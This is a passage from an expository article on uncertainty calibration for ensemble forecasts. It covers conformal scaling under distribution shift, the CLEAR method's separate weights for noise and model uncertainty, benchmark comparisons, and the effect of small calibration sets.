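| Wind power | 83% | 0.93 | 84% | 0.72 |

Scaling by the spread improved the score on all five collections, but the advantage was less consistent with other designs. For an attention-based network, scaling improved the score on the daily series from 0.86 to 0.38 but worsened it on solar power from 0.74 to 0.80. Schweizer and colleagues found that when the estimate of spread is noisy, scaling can become unstable and coverage can fall well below the target.

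### When the data change over time

Time series also break the assumption behind the proof. If conditions change, the new errors no longer come from the same source as the calibration errors, and their ratios are more likely to rank high among the calibration ratios. The cell-counting networks that Gustafsson and colleagues tested lost coverage this way despite adjustment on validation data.

Schweizer and colleagues try to limit the loss of coverage with a sliding window. After each new outcome, they add its ratio to the calibration set, drop the oldest one and compute q again. Coverage then recovers gradually after a change. If normal errors suddenly double relative to the spread, coverage of nominal 90% intervals immediately falls to 59%. It returns to about 81% when new cases make up half of a large window, and to 90% when they fill it. A short window reacts faster, but its q varies more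 by chance.

The window wasn't enough for a series of daily pedestrian counts whose test period included the COVID-19 pandemic. With a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a series, the constant-width intervals covered 81% of outcomes and those scaled by the spread covered 88%. Their scores were 2.13 and 1.23 respectively, much worse than on the other series.

An artificial test shows how much calibrated intervals depend on the spread. Schweizer and colleagues trained networks on a regular wave, added two new oscillations to the test data and switched off the sliding window. A network with dropout gave more varied predictions where it handled the new pattern poorly, and some of its calibrated intervals reached the target coverage. The spread of a network trained to predict quantiles did not react in this way, and none of its calibrated intervals reached the target. Multiplying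 by q can enlarge a spread that reacts to the change, but q itself is calculated from data from before the change.

### CLEAR: separate weights for noise and model uncertainty

A single multiplier also fails if an ensemble misjudges noise and model uncertainty in opposite directions. Suppose the predicted noise is half the correct size and the predicted model uncertainty is twice the correct size. The interval should then be twice as wide where noise dominates and half as wide where model uncertainty dominates. Separate weights of 2 for noise and 0.5 for model uncertainty correct both errors.

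Azizi and colleagues' method, CLEAR, fits these two weights:

1. Take the median of the members' outputs as the centre.
2. Measure model uncertainty by the distances from the median to a low and a high quantile of the members' outputs. For a 95% interval, these are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.
3. Measure noise with a quantile regression, a model trained to predict quantiles directly. It learns from the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the ensemble's median.
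4. Try more than 4,000 values of λ, the weight of model uncertainty divided by the weight of noise. For each one, find the smallest overall scale at which the intervals contain enough calibration outcomes, using the conformal rank.
5. Keep the λ that gives the best interval score on validation data.

The interval runs from

median − γ₁·(noise below) − γ₂·(model uncertainty below)

to

median + γ₁·(noise above) + γ₂·(model uncertainty above),

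where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two weights and γ₂ = λγ₁.

In the running example, the median is 10.2. Interpolating between the five outputs puts the 2.5% quantile at 9.81 and the 97.5% quantile at 12.84, so the model uncertainty is 0.39 below the median and 2.64 above it. With noise of 3.9 on either side, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.8, the interval runs from 6.0 to 16.2. The stray member at 13.1 extends the upper side without pulling the centre towards it. But the outer quantiles of five outputs depend almost entirely on the lowest and highest. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the standard deviation may be better for five members, and quantiles for 100 or more.

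The noise model is fit to residuals because a quantile regression fit directly to the outcomes distorts the noise estimate if it is too simple. A quantile regression that is too simple for the residuals will, at worst, assume equal noise everywhere.

### How CLEAR compared with its rivals

The main tests covered 17 datasets, with ten random splits of each. Each ensemble had 100 copies of one model, usually based on decision trees, each trained on its own resample of the data. The table shows how much wider the other methods' 95% intervals were than CLEAR's once all had the same coverage on the test data, and how much worse they did on the quantile loss, which is equivalent to the interval score.

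| Rival | Extra width | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alone, calibrated | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Quantile regression on outcomes, calibrated | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| Quantile regression on residuals, calibrated | 3% | 9.4% |

CLEAR did best on 15 of the 17 datasets. But the last row shows that most of the gain over ordinary quantile regression came from fitting the quantile regression to residuals. The second weight made the intervals only slightly narrower on average. Its benefit was clearer in a simulation with a 90% target. Where data were sparse, quantile regression on residuals covered too little and the calibrated ensemble's intervals were far too wide. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout.

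In a separate test with neural networks, CLEAR took its model uncertainty from a deep ensemble and its noise estimate from a network trained on many quantiles. Its intervals were 28.6% narrower than those of the ensemble alone and 13.4% narrower than those of the quantile network alone. After conformal calibration of the ensemble and the quantile network, CLEAR's intervals were still 27.9% and 13.2% narrower, and coverage differed by less than 1%. This is the most relevant comparison for deep ensembles, and it suggests that a separate noise estimate helps even when calibration already corrects the width of the spread.

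CLEAR's closest competitor, UACQR, fixes the noise weight at 1 and tunes only the other weight. CLEAR improved the calibrated width by 6.8% to 69.6% over one version of UACQR on 15 of the 17 datasets, but did 15.5% worse on a dataset of insurance costs. Another version of UACQR returned infinitely wide intervals in one of ten runs on the building-energy data.

Azizi and colleagues also looked at house prices in Ames, Iowa, with a 90% target. They gave the models either two inputs or all 80.

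| Method | Two inputs: width (coverage) | All inputs: width (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alone | $107,880 (87%) | $57,594 (89%) |
| Quantile regression | $104,741 (90%) | $62,398 (88%) |
| CLEAR | $95,177 (89%) | $55,910 (88%) |

With two inputs, CLEAR attributed almost all of the width to noise; the ratio of model uncertainty to noise was 0.03. The ratio was 7.7 with all inputs, and 250 with all inputs but only a fifth of the training data. The direction of these changes makes sense, but the last figure can't be taken literally, since removing examples doesn't make house prices less noisy. The chosen λ was 100, the largest value on the grid. The weights also compensate for a poorly fitted noise model, so they don't reliably measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

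Another weakness of CLEAR, shared by Pearce and colleagues' method, is that it adds widths instead of variances. If the weights are right where only one kind of uncertainty matters, the intervals are too wide where both do. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two parts is a choice. Their standard setup also uses the same data to set λ and the overall scale, so the exact conformal guarantee requires a variant with separate data for each.

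### When calibration cases are scarce

The t-interval needs no calibration cases, whereas a finite conformal interval at 95% needs at least 19. With 18 cases, the required rank is ⌈19·0.95⌉ = 19, which is more than the number of cases, so Deng and colleagues set q to infinity. The nine cases in the example allow a finite interval only up to the 90% level.

A calibration set just above the minimum size gives an interval, but its coverage depends heavily on which points happen to be in the set. The 95% guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and any one set gives a fixed q whose coverage may be higher or lower. The table shows the range that contains the actual coverage for 90% of calibration sets, whatever the distribution of the errors.

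| Calibration cases | Ratio used as q | Actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 85% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 2nd largest | 91% to 99% |
| 100 | 5th largest | 91% to 98% |
| 200 | 10th largest | 92% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 94% to 96% |

Even the first row compares well with a t-interval whose assumptions fail, such as the earlier five-member interval, which contained y only 63% of the time. The conformal interval's error is random and shrinks with more calibration cases, whereas that shortfall is systematic.

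With fewer than 19 cases, a user can return to the single factor c and combine it with a t-distribution. If the scaled errors (errors divided by predicted standard deviations) are normal with mean zero and a common scale, a new scaled error divided by c follows a t-distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of calibration cases. For the nine cases, the multiplier is 2.26 and the 95% interval in the running example is 10.7 ± 2.26·2.30·1.37, or 3.6 to 17.8. The normality assumption is doubtful when s comes from only five members, because chance variation in s gives the scaled errors heavy tails. It is more reasonable when variance outputs make up most of the predicted variance.

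Nine cases are too few to show whether the plain t-interval would have been good enough. Its multiplier for predicting one more member is 3.04, and eight of the nine ratios are smaller than that, so it misses one case. An interval with 95% true coverage would miss at least one of nine cases 37% of the time.

Fitting two weights takes more data than fitting one. All the calibration sets in the CLEAR study had at least 150 cases, and Azizi and colleagues warn that smaller ones could cause overfitting. With less data, it is safer to fix the ratio of the weights in advance and calibrate only the overall scale.

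Holding out calibration cases also leaves fewer for training, which matters most when data are scarce. Bootstrap ensembles can avoid this because each resample leaves out some of the examples. The members not trained on a given example can predict it, and the error of that prediction can be used for calibration. Ordinary deep ensembles don't have this option because every member trains on all the examples.
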